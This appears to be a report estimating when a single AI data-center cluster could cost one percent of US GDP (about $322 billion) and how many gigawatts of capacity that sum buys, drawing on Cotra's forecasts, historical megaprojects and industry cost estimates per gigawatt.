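# When could a single AI cluster cost one percent of US GDP, and how large would it be?

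## What does "one percent of US GDP" mean for a cluster, and why that figure?

An AI cluster is a large group of specialized chips on one site, connected by a network fast enough to let them work on a single job. Companies use clusters to train AI models and then to run them for customers. Training adjusts a model's billions of internal numbers until its outputs fit a huge body of data. Many of the largest clusters belong to hyperscalers, the few companies, including Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, that own data centers on the largest scale. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their capacity from such companies.

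Gross domestic product, or GDP, is the value of everything an economy produces in a year. One percent of US GDP is a convenient threshold for when a single site becomes an expense on a national scale. Estimating when a cluster might cost that much requires a fixed dollar amount, a unit of size and rules for which costs to count.

### Units of size

A "cluster" here means a whole campus, including the AI chips and the buildings that house them, on one site or on adjoining sites within about 10 km. Its capital cost covers chips, servers, networking, buildings, cooling, electrical equipment and land, but not electricity, staff or other running costs.

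Owners usually describe a cluster's size in megawatts or gigawatts (a gigawatt is a thousand megawatts, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor). The figure may refer to IT power, which is the electrical capacity the computing hardware needs, or to facility power, which also includes cooling and the losses in transformers and cables. At peak, facility power is usually 1.2 to 1.4 times IT power.

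Nvidia sells its H100 chips, a 2022 model, in servers of eight, each rated at up to 10.2 kilowatts. A cluster of 100,000 chips therefore needs 12,500 servers and about 128 megawatts of IT power, before any allowance for storage and the wider network. It needs roughly 150 to 180 megawatts of facility power, and its owner could accurately quote either figure as the site's capacity. The cost per gigawatt (capital cost divided by capacity) is 17 to 29 percent lower when capacity is measured as facility power. Costs per gigawatt below refer to IT power unless otherwise stated.

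Power is a poor guide to how much computing a site can do, because newer chips do more with each watt. Computing capacity is usually measured in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would match the cluster. One H100 can perform about a thousand trillion 16-bit arithmetic operations a second. A later chip that runs two and a half times as fast in the same number format counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents, regardless of its price or power draw. Price-performance is computing speed per dollar of hardware, and energy efficiency is computing speed per watt. These can improve at different rates, so a given sum of money does not translate into a fixed number of gigawatts.

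### A threshold of $322 billion

The newest dollar figure for US GDP covers the federal fiscal year from October 2025 to September 2026. GDP exceeded $32.2 trillion over that period, according to UA.News' *US debt to external creditors exceeds GDP* (2026), which relays a report in The Hill on data from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. One percent of that is $322 billion, which this report uses as the threshold from here on.

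The figure is secondhand, but only a large error would matter. The Bureau's data are not seasonally adjusted, which makes little difference over four full quarters. Revisions also have little effect. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP Price Index* (2026) gives an advance estimate of 3.4 percent for third-quarter growth, annualized and after inflation; the second estimate, which Advisor Perspectives (2026) quotes, was 4.3 percent. A revision of that size changes one quarter's output by about 0.2 percent and the threshold by about $0.2 billion.

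Older texts give a lower dollar figure for one percent of GDP. In January 2026, Gilson (2026) put it at more than $310 billion in an article for the Stanford Graduate School of Business about the economist Charles Jones's estimate of what the United States should spend each year to reduce risks from AI. Growth and inflation since then account for most of the difference.

One percent of GDP will keep rising. If GDP in current dollars grew by 5 percent a year, one percent of it would reach about $390 billion in 2030. A site that cost $350 billion that year would then pass the fixed threshold used here but fall short of one percent of that year's GDP. A fixed sum lets us compare a cluster of 2026 with one planned for 2030 without forecasting growth, but it makes the threshold somewhat easier to reach the later a cluster is built.

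The comparison with GDP also shows only how large the cost is. GDP measures one year's production, while a cluster's owners may pay its capital cost over several years. Even if they paid for all of a $322 billion cluster in the year it was completed, it would not add one percent to that year's GDP, because many of the chips come from abroad and the Bureau subtracts imports when it calculates GDP.

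### Cotra's cap on spending

The figure of one percent of GDP entered the debate about AI spending through a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. She estimated when anyone could afford the computation needed to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She based the amount of computation on several "biological anchors", such as the computation that a human brain performs over a childhood. To turn that amount into a date, she needed forecasts of hardware prices, the efficiency of algorithms and willingness to spend. She defined willingness to spend as how much a developer would pay for the computation in the single most expensive training run, which is slightly different from the cost of a cluster.

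Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* sets out Cotra's assumptions about spending on the most expensive training run. Cotra assumed that this run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and that spending would double every two years until 2040. She worked backwards to that growth rate from what companies would pay for a whole project and the share that would go on computation for the final training run. After 2040, the doubling time would lengthen until spending reached a cap of one percent of the GDP of the largest national economy. Spending would then grow only as fast as that economy, at an assumed 3 percent a year.

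Fifteen years of growth at that pace would multiply spending by about 180. The most expensive training run in 2040 would then cost about $180 billion, slightly less than one percent even of 2020 US GDP, which was about $21 trillion. The cap therefore has little effect on the first two decades of her forecast. It is needed later because the model runs to 2100, and spending that doubles every two years would eventually exceed the GDP of any economy growing at 3 percent.

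Cotra considered using a share of gross world product, the output of all countries together, but chose a share of US GDP because it had more reference points. When she used gross world product, she found that she wanted a smaller fraction, because she expected coordination across the world to remain weaker than coordination within something the size of a nation, however international companies became. She said she was unsure about the choice and sketched a more careful method, which would estimate the surplus that a transformative model would create, the part of it that the developer could keep, and the size of the leading firm at the time, and then work out what a rational firm would invest.

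Such a calculation could be too low or too high. Spending could exceed what a profit-seeking firm would justify if some of the money came from budgets that expect no return on schedule, such as those for philanthropy or exploration. Cotra thought spending was more likely to fall short, because although transformative AI might be more profitable than anything before it, a firm could still fail to raise as much capital as that prospect warranted.

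The one-percent figure is therefore Cotra's judgment about what an economy would tolerate, based on precedent rather than a theory of investment. She also applied it to the cost of a training run. A run occupies a cluster for only months, so it costs a fraction of the cluster's price, and a cluster that costs one percent of GDP is much less extreme than a run that does.

### A far lower forecast

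Two years after Cotra's report, the Forecasting Research Institute put a similar question to 80 superforecasters, people who had been unusually accurate in earlier forecasting contests, and 89 experts on existential risks in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Between June and October 2022, they forecast how much the computation for the largest AI experiment would cost by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. The superforecasters' median forecast for 2024 was $35 million. Their medians for 2024 and 2050 imply that the cost would double every 8.4 years.

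The superforecasters' path leads to a run costing about $300 million in 2050, roughly a thousandth of the one-percent threshold of $322 billion. If that growth rate continued, the largest run would not reach the threshold until the 2130s, whereas Cotra's path comes near it in the 2040s.

The forecasts differ partly because of their methods. Hadshar reports that many of the tournament's participants estimated current costs and applied a modest multiplier, whereas Cotra reasoned from what a developer would have an incentive to pay. She also expected the most expensive runs to stay unreleased and to cost two to eight times as much as the known ones. The participants did not mention this possibility in their forecasts, although the question covered unreleased runs. Multiplying $35 million by eight gives $280 million, which is close to Cotra's conservative figure of $300 million for 2025 but far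 below her main one.

Both starting points looked poor by 2023. By then, the research group Epoch AI had estimated that the most expensive run to date cost more than the superforecasters' median for the end of 2024, but less than a tenth of Cotra's $1 billion for 2025. Cotra had already become more doubtful of a billion-dollar run by 2025 when she revised her model in 2022. The superforecasters had two more years of evidence and a nearer date to forecast, but their median was still exceeded within months. Only 31 or 32 of them answered each question on costs and efficiency, so the median reflects the views of a small group. The experts' forecasts tended to be closer to Cotra's, by around a factor of ten.

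Disagreement over spending growth moves the main result of Cotra's model by decades. With her own inputs, the model gives a probability of about 46 percent that the computation for transformative AI is affordable by 2050. With the superforecasters' median forecasts for spending, hardware prices and algorithms, it gives about 20 percent. Hadshar found that, of these inputs, the doubling time of spending contributed most to the difference.

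### The Manhattan Project and Apollo

The Manhattan Project and Apollo are the usual reference points for spending as a share of US output, but people often quote them carelessly. Each program's total cost was much larger than its cost in the peak year. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost about $2 billion in the dollars of its time. That was about twice its peak-year cost of a little over $0.9 billion, when US GDP was about $225 billion. Apollo, which put people on the Moon, cost about $25 billion, roughly eight times its peak of about $3 billion in 1966, when GDP was a little over $800 billion.

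| | Dearest year, as a share of GDP | Total, as a share of one year's GDP | Same share of GDP today, for the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | about 0.4% | about 0.9% | about $290 billion |
| Apollo | about 0.4% | about 3% | about $1 trillion |
| Cluster at the threshold, built evenly over three years | about 0.33% | 1% | $322 billion |

A cluster's capital cost is a total, so it should be compared with the total costs of the Manhattan Project and Apollo. Relative to GDP, a cluster at the threshold would cost slightly more than the Manhattan Project and about a third as much as Apollo. Spread over three years, it would take a smaller share of GDP each year than either program did at its peak. Cotra's cap of one percent of GDP applies to a training run, whose cost falls within about a year, so spending at the cap would be about two and a half times the peak annual rate of either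 program.

Both programs, however, spread their spending across several sites. The Manhattan Project's plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, took about 60 percent of its money, or roughly half a percent of GDP. Oak Ridge is the closest precedent in either program for so much spending in one place, and a cluster costing one percent of GDP would be almost twice as large relative to the economy. The government also paid for both programs out of taxes and borrowing and did not need to show a return, so they are evidence of what the country could afford but little evidence of what private investors would finance.

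### What counts toward the threshold

A cluster reaches the threshold when the total purchase price of everything in place on the site at one time is $322 billion. This total includes the chips, whoever owns them. On many campuses one company owns the land and buildings while a tenant buys or leases the servers, so the landlord's figure alone may leave out the most expensive part. Equipment counts at the price its buyer paid, with no deduction for age. Sites in different parts of the country count separately, even if one company owns them all and announces them as one project.

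When an owner replaces old chips, the price of the new chips replaces the price of the old ones in the cluster's total cost. This matters most over a long build, because AI chips may go out of use after several years while the buildings around them last for decades.

Suppose a company adds one hall a year for six years. Each hall costs $15 billion and holds chips and servers worth $35 billion, which the company replaces at the same price after four years. It refits the first hall in the fifth year and the second in the sixth.

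| Year | New hall with its chips ($bn) | Replacement chips ($bn) | Spent to date ($bn) | In place at year's end ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 50 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 50 | 0 | 150 | 150 |
| 4 | 50 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| 5 | 50 | 35 | 285 | 250 |
| 6 | 50 | 35 | 370 | 300 |

By the end of the sixth year, the company has spent $370 billion, well over the threshold, but the site has never held more than $300 billion of buildings and equipment. If the company then only replaces chips, its cumulative spending will keep rising by tens of billions of dollars a year, but the cluster will never reach the threshold. A press release could therefore accurately promise "$370 billion over six years" for a $300 billion cluster.

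The same rule determines the date. Equipment counts toward the $322 billion from the day it is on the site, so an announcement, a signed loan or an order for chips does not count.

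## What does a gigawatt cost, and how many does one percent of GDP buy?

Published estimates for a one-gigawatt AI data center run from about $30 billion to $80 billion. At the lowest price, $322 billion would pay for almost 11 gigawatts, and at the highest, about 4. The estimates assume different chips and measure power at different points in the building, and only some include a power plant, so they need some conversion before they can be compared.

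### What the money pays for

Most of the money goes on racks, the large cabinets in which Nvidia now sells its AI chips. A GB200 NVL72 rack, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, holds 72 graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most of the computing in AI), along with ordinary processors, memory and the wiring between them. The GB300 is an improved Blackwell rack. Vera Rubin is the generation after Blackwell, and cloud companies were testing its first systems in mid-2026.

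Epoch AI's model of a typical gigawatt site adds up the cost of each part. Epoch finds the number of racks by dividing one gigawatt of IT power by the power that a GB200 rack needs, then multiplies by a price per rack from the research firm SemiAnalysis. It treats the rest of the computing equipment as networking. For the building, it averages a construction cost index from the consultancy Turner & Townsend across the main US markets and adds 7 to 10 percent for liquid cooling. It also adds the cost of fiber cables and of substations, which connect the site to high-voltage lines. For land, it multiplies the usual number of acres per megawatt, drawn from 18 large sites, by the average price of data center land in October 2024. The model leaves out the cost of a power plant because Epoch assumes that all the electricity comes from the grid.

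Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its database of real sites gives a cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. Servers and networking account for $26 billion of this, and the building, land and utility connections for $12 billion.

The brokerage Bernstein published a finer breakdown in autumn 2025, which Investing.com reported in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Bernstein's total is $35 billion per gigawatt, or $5.9 million per GB200 rack, of which $3.4 million is for computing hardware and $2.5 million is for the physical infrastructure around it. Bernstein's percentages work out roughly as follows.

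| Part of the cost | Share | $bn per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 39% | 13.7 |
| Networking | 13% | 4.6 |
| Ordinary processors and storage | 4–5% | 1.5 |
| Electrical and mechanical systems, including cooling | about 33% | 11.5 |
| Building, land and the rest | about 10% | 3.7 |

The electrical and mechanical share includes about $2.1 billion for generators and turbines, $1.8 billion for transformers and $1.4 billion for the batteries and switches that bridge a power cut. Cooling costs another $1.4 billion. The last row is what remains after Bernstein's other shares, and it covers both the building shell and the land, so even a large rise in land prices would barely change the total.

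Three estimates from 2026 can be split in the same way. In *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026), Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, an economist at Columbia Business School, prices a 200-megawatt campus with about 1,170 GB300 racks at $8.2 billion, or $41 billion per gigawatt. Computing hardware accounts for $5.6 billion of the total, the facility for $2.2 billion and additional power infrastructure for $0.4 billion.

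Bloomberg's estimate is the lowest, at about $30 billion for a gigawatt near Abilene, Texas. Exame's *Chips, refrigeração e energia* (2026) gives the main items: $17.1 billion for chips and servers, $3 billion for electrical systems, $1.66 billion for cooling and $2.79 billion set aside for overruns.

The highest of the three estimates comes from Young Liu, chairman of Foxconn, the Taiwanese company that assembles many of Nvidia's racks. *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* (Mujtaba) reports that Liu said a gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems would cost up to $47 billion and include 3,557 racks at about $9.1 million each. The racks would cost about $32.4 billion, leaving up to $14.6 billion for everything else.

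| Estimate | Computing hardware ($bn) | Everything else ($bn) | Total per gigawatt, as published ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg | 17 | 13 | 30 |
| Bernstein (GB200) | 20 | 15 | 35 |
| Epoch AI (GB200) | 26 | 12 | 38 |
| Van Nieuwerburgh (GB300) | 28 | 13 | 41 |
| Foxconn (Vera Rubin) | 32 | 15 | 47 |

The five estimates differ mainly in the cost of the computers, which varies by almost a factor of two. Their figures for buildings, cooling, electrical systems and land are all between $12 billion and $15 billion.

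Construction costs may be less certain than the agreement among these estimates suggests. Exame reports that the property consultancy Cushman & Wakefield puts the average cost of new data centers in the United States and Canada, excluding chips, at $17.6 million per megawatt, or $17.6 billion per gigawatt. The construction costs it reports have risen by an average of 21 percent since its late 2024 edition. Replacing Epoch's $12 billion with this figure would raise Epoch's total from $38 billion to about $44 billion. However, the average covers many ordinary-sized projects, and a campus of several gigawatts might be cheaper to build per megawatt or might drive up local wages and equipment prices.

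Some ranges in the press mix the cost of a building with the cost of a data center including its computers. BGR's *How Much Does It Cost To Build A Data Center?* gives $10 million to $20 million per megawatt ($10 billion to $20 billion per gigawatt) for "AI-optimized" data centers and $45 billion to $55 billion per gigawatt for hyperscalers, as if the two kinds of owner paid very different prices. The first range is about what the estimates above allow for a site without computers.

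### Which gigawatt?

In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* put the typical cost at $44 billion per gigawatt, with $30 billion for IT hardware and $14 billion for other costs. Epoch's current figure of $38 billion does not mean that data centers have become 14 percent cheaper, because the older figure is per gigawatt of server power, which excludes the power used by switches, management computers and other equipment between the servers.

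According to Epoch AI, the servers in a data center running at its peak use 1.53 watts for each watt that their GPUs use. All the IT equipment together uses 1.14 times as much as the servers, and the whole facility uses about 1.4 times as much as the IT equipment. One gigawatt of GPUs would therefore need a facility of about 2.4 gigawatts.

Dividing $44 billion by 1.14 gives the same building's price per gigawatt of IT power, $38.6 billion. This almost exactly matches the current figure, and both of its parts match too. Dividing again by 1.3, a typical ratio of facility power to IT power, gives the building's price per gigawatt of facility power, just under $30 billion, which is the lower figure Epoch has published in both years.

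The ratio of facility power to IT power depends on how the owner cools the site. Epoch uses 1.2 for hyperscalers such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for most others. Google's annual average is 1.09, but a site needs enough capacity for its hottest days. The conversions below use 1.2, which seems the better choice for a cluster at the threshold because its owner would have strong reasons to cool it efficiently.

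Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate of $41 billion is per gigawatt of facility power. Only 167 of his 200 megawatts reach the IT equipment, so his estimate is equivalent to $49 billion per gigawatt of IT power.

Bernstein's gigawatt is probably facility power as well. At $5.9 million per rack, $35 billion buys about 5,930 racks, or one per 169 kilowatts. That is close to Van Nieuwerburgh's campus, which has one rack per 171 kilowatts of facility power, although each rack itself draws only 142 kilowatts. Bernstein also expects a yearly electricity bill of $1.3 billion at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, which is the cost of running one gigawatt continuously for a year. The bill would be higher if cooling needed power beyond that gigawatt. If the gigawatt is facility power, Bernstein's estimate is equivalent to $42 billion per gigawatt of IT power.

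There is less evidence about what Foxconn's figure covers. Liu gave the same $1.3 billion electricity bill, which suggests that his gigawatt also covers the whole facility. If so, his estimate would be $56 billion per gigawatt of IT power.

The conversions leave the estimates, if anything, further apart, but they now rise with each newer generation of chips. A gigawatt of IT power costs $38 billion to $42 billion with GB200 racks, $49 billion with GB300 racks and perhaps $56 billion with Vera Rubin. Bloomberg's estimate is still lower than the rest, at $30 billion or $36 billion depending on which definition of a gigawatt it uses.

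### What drives the price of the hardware

Comparing Bernstein's estimate with Foxconn's isolates the effect of the chip generation unusually well, because the two allow nearly the same amount for physical infrastructure. Bernstein's $2.5 million per rack comes to $14.8 billion per gigawatt, and Foxconn's figures leave $14.6 billion. Almost all of the $12 billion difference between their totals is therefore in the computing hardware. A Vera Rubin rack takes about 1.7 times as much of the site's power as a GB200 rack in Bernstein's estimate, but costs about 2.7 times as much.

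The true increase may be smaller. 董 writes in *鸿海董事长：每1GW Vera Rubin数据中心，资本开支高达470亿美元* that Liu was quoting data, so the $47 billion is not necessarily Foxconn's own calculation. Other sources also give lower prices for the rack. A May 2026 headline on the same Chinese news site, Wallstreetcn, gives $7.8 million, twice the price of a Blackwell rack, and Mujtaba cites a Morgan Stanley estimate of around $8 million. At $7.8 million per rack, Foxconn's total would fall from $47 billion to about $42 billion, or $51 billion per gigawatt of IT power.

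Epoch's model would not show such an increase, because it applies the same cost per gigawatt to every site, whatever its chips and whenever it opened. Epoch's researchers did this because they found that the price of AI chips per watt had hardly changed over time. BGR quotes Epoch's cost estimate for xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis, which is $12.9 billion for about 340 megawatts, or again $38 billion per gigawatt. Epoch's costs for individual sites therefore cannot be used to check that figure. A $322 billion cluster would mostly hold racks of the Vera Rubin generation or later, and for those the recent prices are better evidence than an average over older chips, although one expensive generation does not show that the long, nearly flat trend has ended.

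Bernstein estimates that Nvidia keeps about 70 percent of its revenue from GPU systems as gross profit, meaning revenue less the direct cost of production. This profit makes up about 29 percent of the cost of the data center, or about $10 billion per gigawatt, while the factory that makes the GPU chips receives about $1.1 billion. Nvidia's price therefore depends much more on what customers will pay than on what the chips cost to make, and stronger competition could lower the cost of a gigawatt even if the technology stayed the same.

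Some large buyers already avoid part of this margin. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips and have other firms help develop and manufacture them. Bernstein puts the margin on such custom chips at around 50 percent and calculates that racks of them would cut the total cost of a data center by about 19 percent. Its $35 billion estimate would then fall to about $28 billion, and the cost per gigawatt of IT power to about $34 billion. At that price, one percent of GDP would buy more than 9 gigawatts instead of fewer than 8. The saving is modest because the owner still needs the same building, power supply and cooling.

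### Nvidia's own figures

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has given several prices for a gigawatt, and most are higher than the independent estimates. On an earnings call in August 2025, Nvidia put the cost at $50 billion to $60 billion. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, thought Nvidia was looking ahead to later generations of chips, which would cost more per rack and per gigawatt. He noted that Nvidia's rivals Broadcom and AMD put chip suppliers' potential sales at only $15 billion to $20 billion per gigawatt, which fits his own total better.

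Prices since then partly support Rasgon. Huang's most recent figure is $50 billion, which he gave at an Nvidia conference in Berlin on October 21, 2026. According to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia GTC Berlin Keynote*, that includes land, power, the building shell, computing equipment, networking, storage and cooling. EconoTimes' *Huang Says Telecom Infrastructure Could Support Distributed AI Networks* (2026) gives the same sum and much the same list. Foxconn's $47 billion for Vera Rubin is close to Huang's figure.

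Huang used a round number in a sales argument that a site costing $50 billion and earning $40 billion a year loses about $10 billion if it opens three months late. He did not say whether he meant IT power or facility power. If he meant facility power, his estimate works out to $60 billion per gigawatt of IT power. "Power" in his list could also mean anything from a grid connection to a complete power plant.

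Huang also said in his March 2026 keynote, recorded in NVIDIA's *Transcript* (2026), that a gigawatt factory costs about $40 billion over 15 years "even when you put nothing on it". This is around three times what other sources give for a site without computers, but he was spreading the cost over the life of the building and may have included running costs. Construction at $14.6 billion plus 15 years of electricity at $1.3 billion a year comes to $34 billion, and maintenance or interest could easily account for the rest. Adding the price of the computers to his $40 billion would therefore not give a capital cost.

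The Daily Star's *AI dreams crash into stark $7tn reality* attributes to Huang a still higher range of $60 billion to $80 billion per gigawatt. This may be the sum of $40 billion and $20–32 billion of hardware, which comes to $60–72 billion. The $50 billion figure is more useful because it comes with a list of what it includes.

### The price of a power plant

Several planned campuses will have their own gas-fired power plants because the grid cannot supply them soon enough. The cost of an on-site plant counts toward the threshold, but the cost of a distant plant that sells power through the grid does not. The same cluster could therefore cost more in one state than in another only because its owner had to build a power plant.

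The Japanese company SoftBank plans a 10-gigawatt data center campus in southern Ohio. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026) puts Japanese funding for the project's 9.2 gigawatts of gas-fired generation at $33.3 billion, or $3.6 billion per gigawatt. A SoftBank subsidiary will also invest $4.2 billion in transmission lines with the local utility, or about $0.4 billion per gigawatt of the campus. Both sums are planned spending.

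A power plant has to supply the cooling as well as the computers, so each gigawatt of IT power needs 1.2 gigawatts of generation, which costs $4.3 billion at the Ohio price. This adds about 9 percent to a site that would otherwise cost $50 billion per gigawatt. The addition should be smaller for estimates that already include some generating equipment. Bernstein's includes $2.1 billion per gigawatt for generators and turbines, and Huang's may include the entire plant.

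The budget for a planned campus in Paducah, Kentucky, is hard to reconcile with these costs. CNA reported in July 2026 that the power company NextEra Energy and the investment firm Brookfield planned to spend $100 billion there on a 1.8-gigawatt campus with more than 1.2 gigawatts of computing capacity, up to 2 gigawatts of gas-fired power and 2.6 gigawatts of battery storage. At the Ohio price, the gas plant would cost about $7 billion. The remaining $93 billion is $77 billion per gigawatt of computing capacity, well above every itemized estimate.

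The batteries must explain some of the gap, and the site could be larger than 1.2 gigawatts, since the figure given is "more than 1.2 gigawatts." The campus will also not reach its full size until 2032, so the budget may assume later, more expensive chips, or include replacements for the first chips if the owner replaces them before the last hall opens. The companies had not yet signed final agreements. Even so, Paducah is a reason to think the estimates above are more likely too low than too high for a site that has to secure its own power.

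### How many gigawatts for $322 billion?

The conversion is a single division:

gigawatts of IT power = threshold ÷ cost per gigawatt of IT power

If the site includes its own power plant, the cost of generation joins the denominator, multiplied by 1.2 to cover cooling and losses:

gigawatts of IT power = threshold ÷ (cost per gigawatt of IT power + 1.2 × cost per gigawatt of generation)

The table applies both versions to the threshold of $322 billion.

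| Cost per gigawatt of IT power | IT power (GW) | Facility power (GW) | IT power if the site also has gas plants (GW) | Where the cost comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $35bn | 9.2 | 11.0 | 8.2 | Bernstein, with custom chips |
| $38bn | 8.5 | 10.2 | 7.6 | Epoch AI |
| $44bn | 7.3 | 8.8 | 6.7 | Epoch's hardware with Cushman & Wakefield's construction cost |
| $50bn | 6.4 | 7.7 | 5.9 | Van Nieuwerburgh, rounded up |
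| $56bn | 5.8 | 6.9 | 5.3 | Foxconn, for Vera Rubin |
| $60bn | 5.4 | 6.4 | 5.0 | Huang, if he meant facility power |

The older value of $310 billion for one percent of GDP would make every result about 4 percent smaller.

In the row for $50 billion per gigawatt, $322 billion buys 6.44 gigawatts of IT power. That is enough for about 45,000 GB300 racks at 142 kilowatts each, or about 3.3 million GPUs. If the ratio of facility power to IT power is 1.2, the owner would have to obtain 7.7 gigawatts from the grid. A less efficient site, with a ratio of 1.4, would need 9.0 gigawatts for the same computers.

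If the grid cannot deliver the power, gas plants for 7.7 gigawatts would cost $28 billion at the Ohio price and bring the whole site to $350 billion. With its share of the plants included, each gigawatt of IT power would cost $54.3 billion, so $322 billion would buy a smaller cluster, with 5.9 gigawatts of IT power and 7.1 gigawatts of facility power. Of that total, $296 billion would go to the cluster and $26 billion to the gas plants. A prudent owner would also build some spare generating capacity, as the Paducah plan does with 2 gigawatts of gas for a 1.8-gigawatt campus, but this would shrink the cluster by less than another tenth of a gigawatt.

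The number of gigawatts depends most on the price of the computing hardware, which accounts for roughly $35 billion of the $50 billion cost per gigawatt of IT power. If hardware cost only $26 billion per gigawatt, as Epoch estimates, one percent of GDP would buy 7.9 gigawatts. If it cost $39 billion, as Foxconn's figures imply, the same money would buy 6.0. Construction cost matters less. Raising it from Epoch's $12 billion to Cushman & Wakefield's $17.6 billion lowers the result from 6.9 to 6.1 gigawatts, and adding a power plant subtracts half a gigawatt. Mistaking facility power for IT power changes the result by about one gigawatt, more than either of those.

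The number of gigawatts that one percent of GDP buys is that sum divided by the cost per gigawatt, so the same saving adds more capacity when the cost is already low. A fall from $60 billion to $55 billion per gigawatt adds half a gigawatt, while a fall from $40 billion to $35 billion adds more than one. Errors in the cost estimate therefore change the result more at the low end of the cost range, which rests mainly on Bernstein's figure for custom chips.

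This report uses a central estimate of $50 billion per gigawatt of IT power, excluding the cost of a power plant. Van Nieuwerburgh's detailed estimate for GB300 racks is almost the same, as is Foxconn's estimate for Vera Rubin at the lower rack price. At this cost, one gigawatt is about 0.16 percent of US GDP, and one percent of GDP buys a cluster with about 6.4 gigawatts of IT power, or 7.7 gigawatts of facility power. A range of $35 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt gives cluster sizes of 5.4 to 9.2 gigawatts of IT power, or 6.4 to 11 gigawatts of facility power. A company that fills its site with its own chips would probably get a cluster near the upper end of that size range, and one that buys Vera Rubin racks at mid-2026 prices would probably get one near the lower end. Later chips may change these costs, but a more expensive rack wouldn't necessarily raise the cost per gigawatt, because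 it may also draw more power.

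## Will better chips raise or lower the number of gigawatts?

Better chips can raise or lower the number of gigawatts a given budget buys, depending on whether computing per dollar or computing per watt improves faster. More computing per dollar lowers the price of a given job, while more computing per watt lowers the power it needs. If the price falls faster than the power, each gigawatt costs less and the budget buys more of them. If the power falls faster, each gigawatt costs more and the budget buys fewer.

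### Dollars per watt

hardware dollars per watt = (computing speed per watt) ÷ (computing speed per dollar)

The first term on the right is energy efficiency and the second is price-performance. Computing speed appears in both and cancels, so the relation holds for any unit of speed. If efficiency grows by 40 percent a year and price-performance by 30 percent, hardware cost per watt grows by about 8 percent a year (1.40 ÷ 1.30 ≈ 1.08).

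Suppose a chip draws 1,000 watts and costs $20,000. Its successor is twice as fast, draws the same power and costs $30,000. Each unit of computing is 25 percent cheaper, but the chip costs $30 per watt instead of $20. Filling a one-gigawatt building with the new chip therefore costs 50 percent more and provides twice the computing.

The relation covers only the hardware, which accounts for about $35 billion of the central estimate of $50 billion per gigawatt of IT power. The size of the buildings, cooling and electrical systems depends mainly on the power they must handle and very little on chip speed. A 10 percent change in hardware cost per watt therefore changes the cost of the whole site by about 7 percent.

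### A nearly flat trend since 2019

The best long series comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025). The paper collected data on about 500 systems and fitted growth rates to the 57 that were among the world's ten fastest when they opened, between January 2019 and March 2025.

| Leading systems | Growth per year | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Computing speed (16-bit) | 2.5× | 2.4–2.7× |
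| Facility power | 2.0× | 1.6–2.2× |
| Hardware cost, in 2025 dollars | 1.9× | 1.8–2.1× |
| Speed per watt | 1.34× | 1.25–1.43× |

Dividing growth in cost by growth in power gives 0.95, a fall of 5 percent a year in cost per watt. The relation above instead gives a rise of 2 percent a year, since price-performance grew by 2.5 ÷ 1.9, or 1.32 times a year, and 1.34 ÷ 1.32 is about 1.02. The results differ because Pilz and colleagues fitted and rounded each growth rate separately. By either calculation, hardware cost per watt changed little after inflation, while computing speed grew more than 200-fold.

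Their forecast for 2030 also keeps hardware cost per watt nearly constant. Colossus, the leading system in March 2025, had about $7 billion of hardware and needed 300 megawatts, or $23 per watt. They forecast that the leading system in 2030 will have $200 billion of hardware and need 9 gigawatts of facility power, or $22 per watt.

Comparing individual machines is less reassuring. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's Summit, the leading system of 2019, cost about $200 million in 2025 dollars and needed 13 megawatts, or $15 per watt. Cost per watt rose by about 7 percent a year from Summit to Colossus. But Summit was a government purchase, and public buyers often get larger discounts. Pilz and colleagues also expect one in ten of their cost figures to be wrong by more than a factor of three, so the trend across 57 systems deserves more weight than a comparison of any two.

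Newer figures suggest that hardware cost per watt is falling by about 3 percent a year in current dollars, because price-performance is growing slightly faster than energy efficiency. Epoch AI measured price-performance by dividing the combined speed of the AI chips sold in each quarter by the money spent on them. From 2023 to 2025, it grew by 49 percent a year after inflation, with a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent, and by 45 percent in current dollars. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that efficiency grows by roughly 40 percent a year.

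The two growth rates cover slightly different chips. The efficiency figure matches one in Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), which covers the best chips in 16-bit arithmetic over a longer period, whereas the price figure covers all chips bought. Price-performance also improves in jumps. It grew by only 6 percent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Blackwell chips took over. A single generation can therefore be far from the trend, as the newest one is.

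### The step from Blackwell to Rubin

The Morgan Stanley prices in the table below come from the Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million*. Bernstein's price for a Vera Rubin rack matches Foxconn's, so the two may come from the same source. Power per rack is calculated from the site estimates in the previous section.

| Rack | Price ($m) | Facility power per rack (kW) | Hardware dollars per watt |
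|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 (Bernstein) | 3.4 | 169 | 20 |
| GB300 (Morgan Stanley) | 4.0 | 171 | 23 |
| Vera Rubin (Morgan Stanley) | 7.8 | 281 | 28 |
| Vera Rubin (Bernstein) | 9.1 | 281 | 32 |

Over about two years, hardware cost per watt rose by 38 to 61 percent, or 17 to 27 percent a year. The true rise may be larger, because the GB200 figure includes the network between racks and the others may not.

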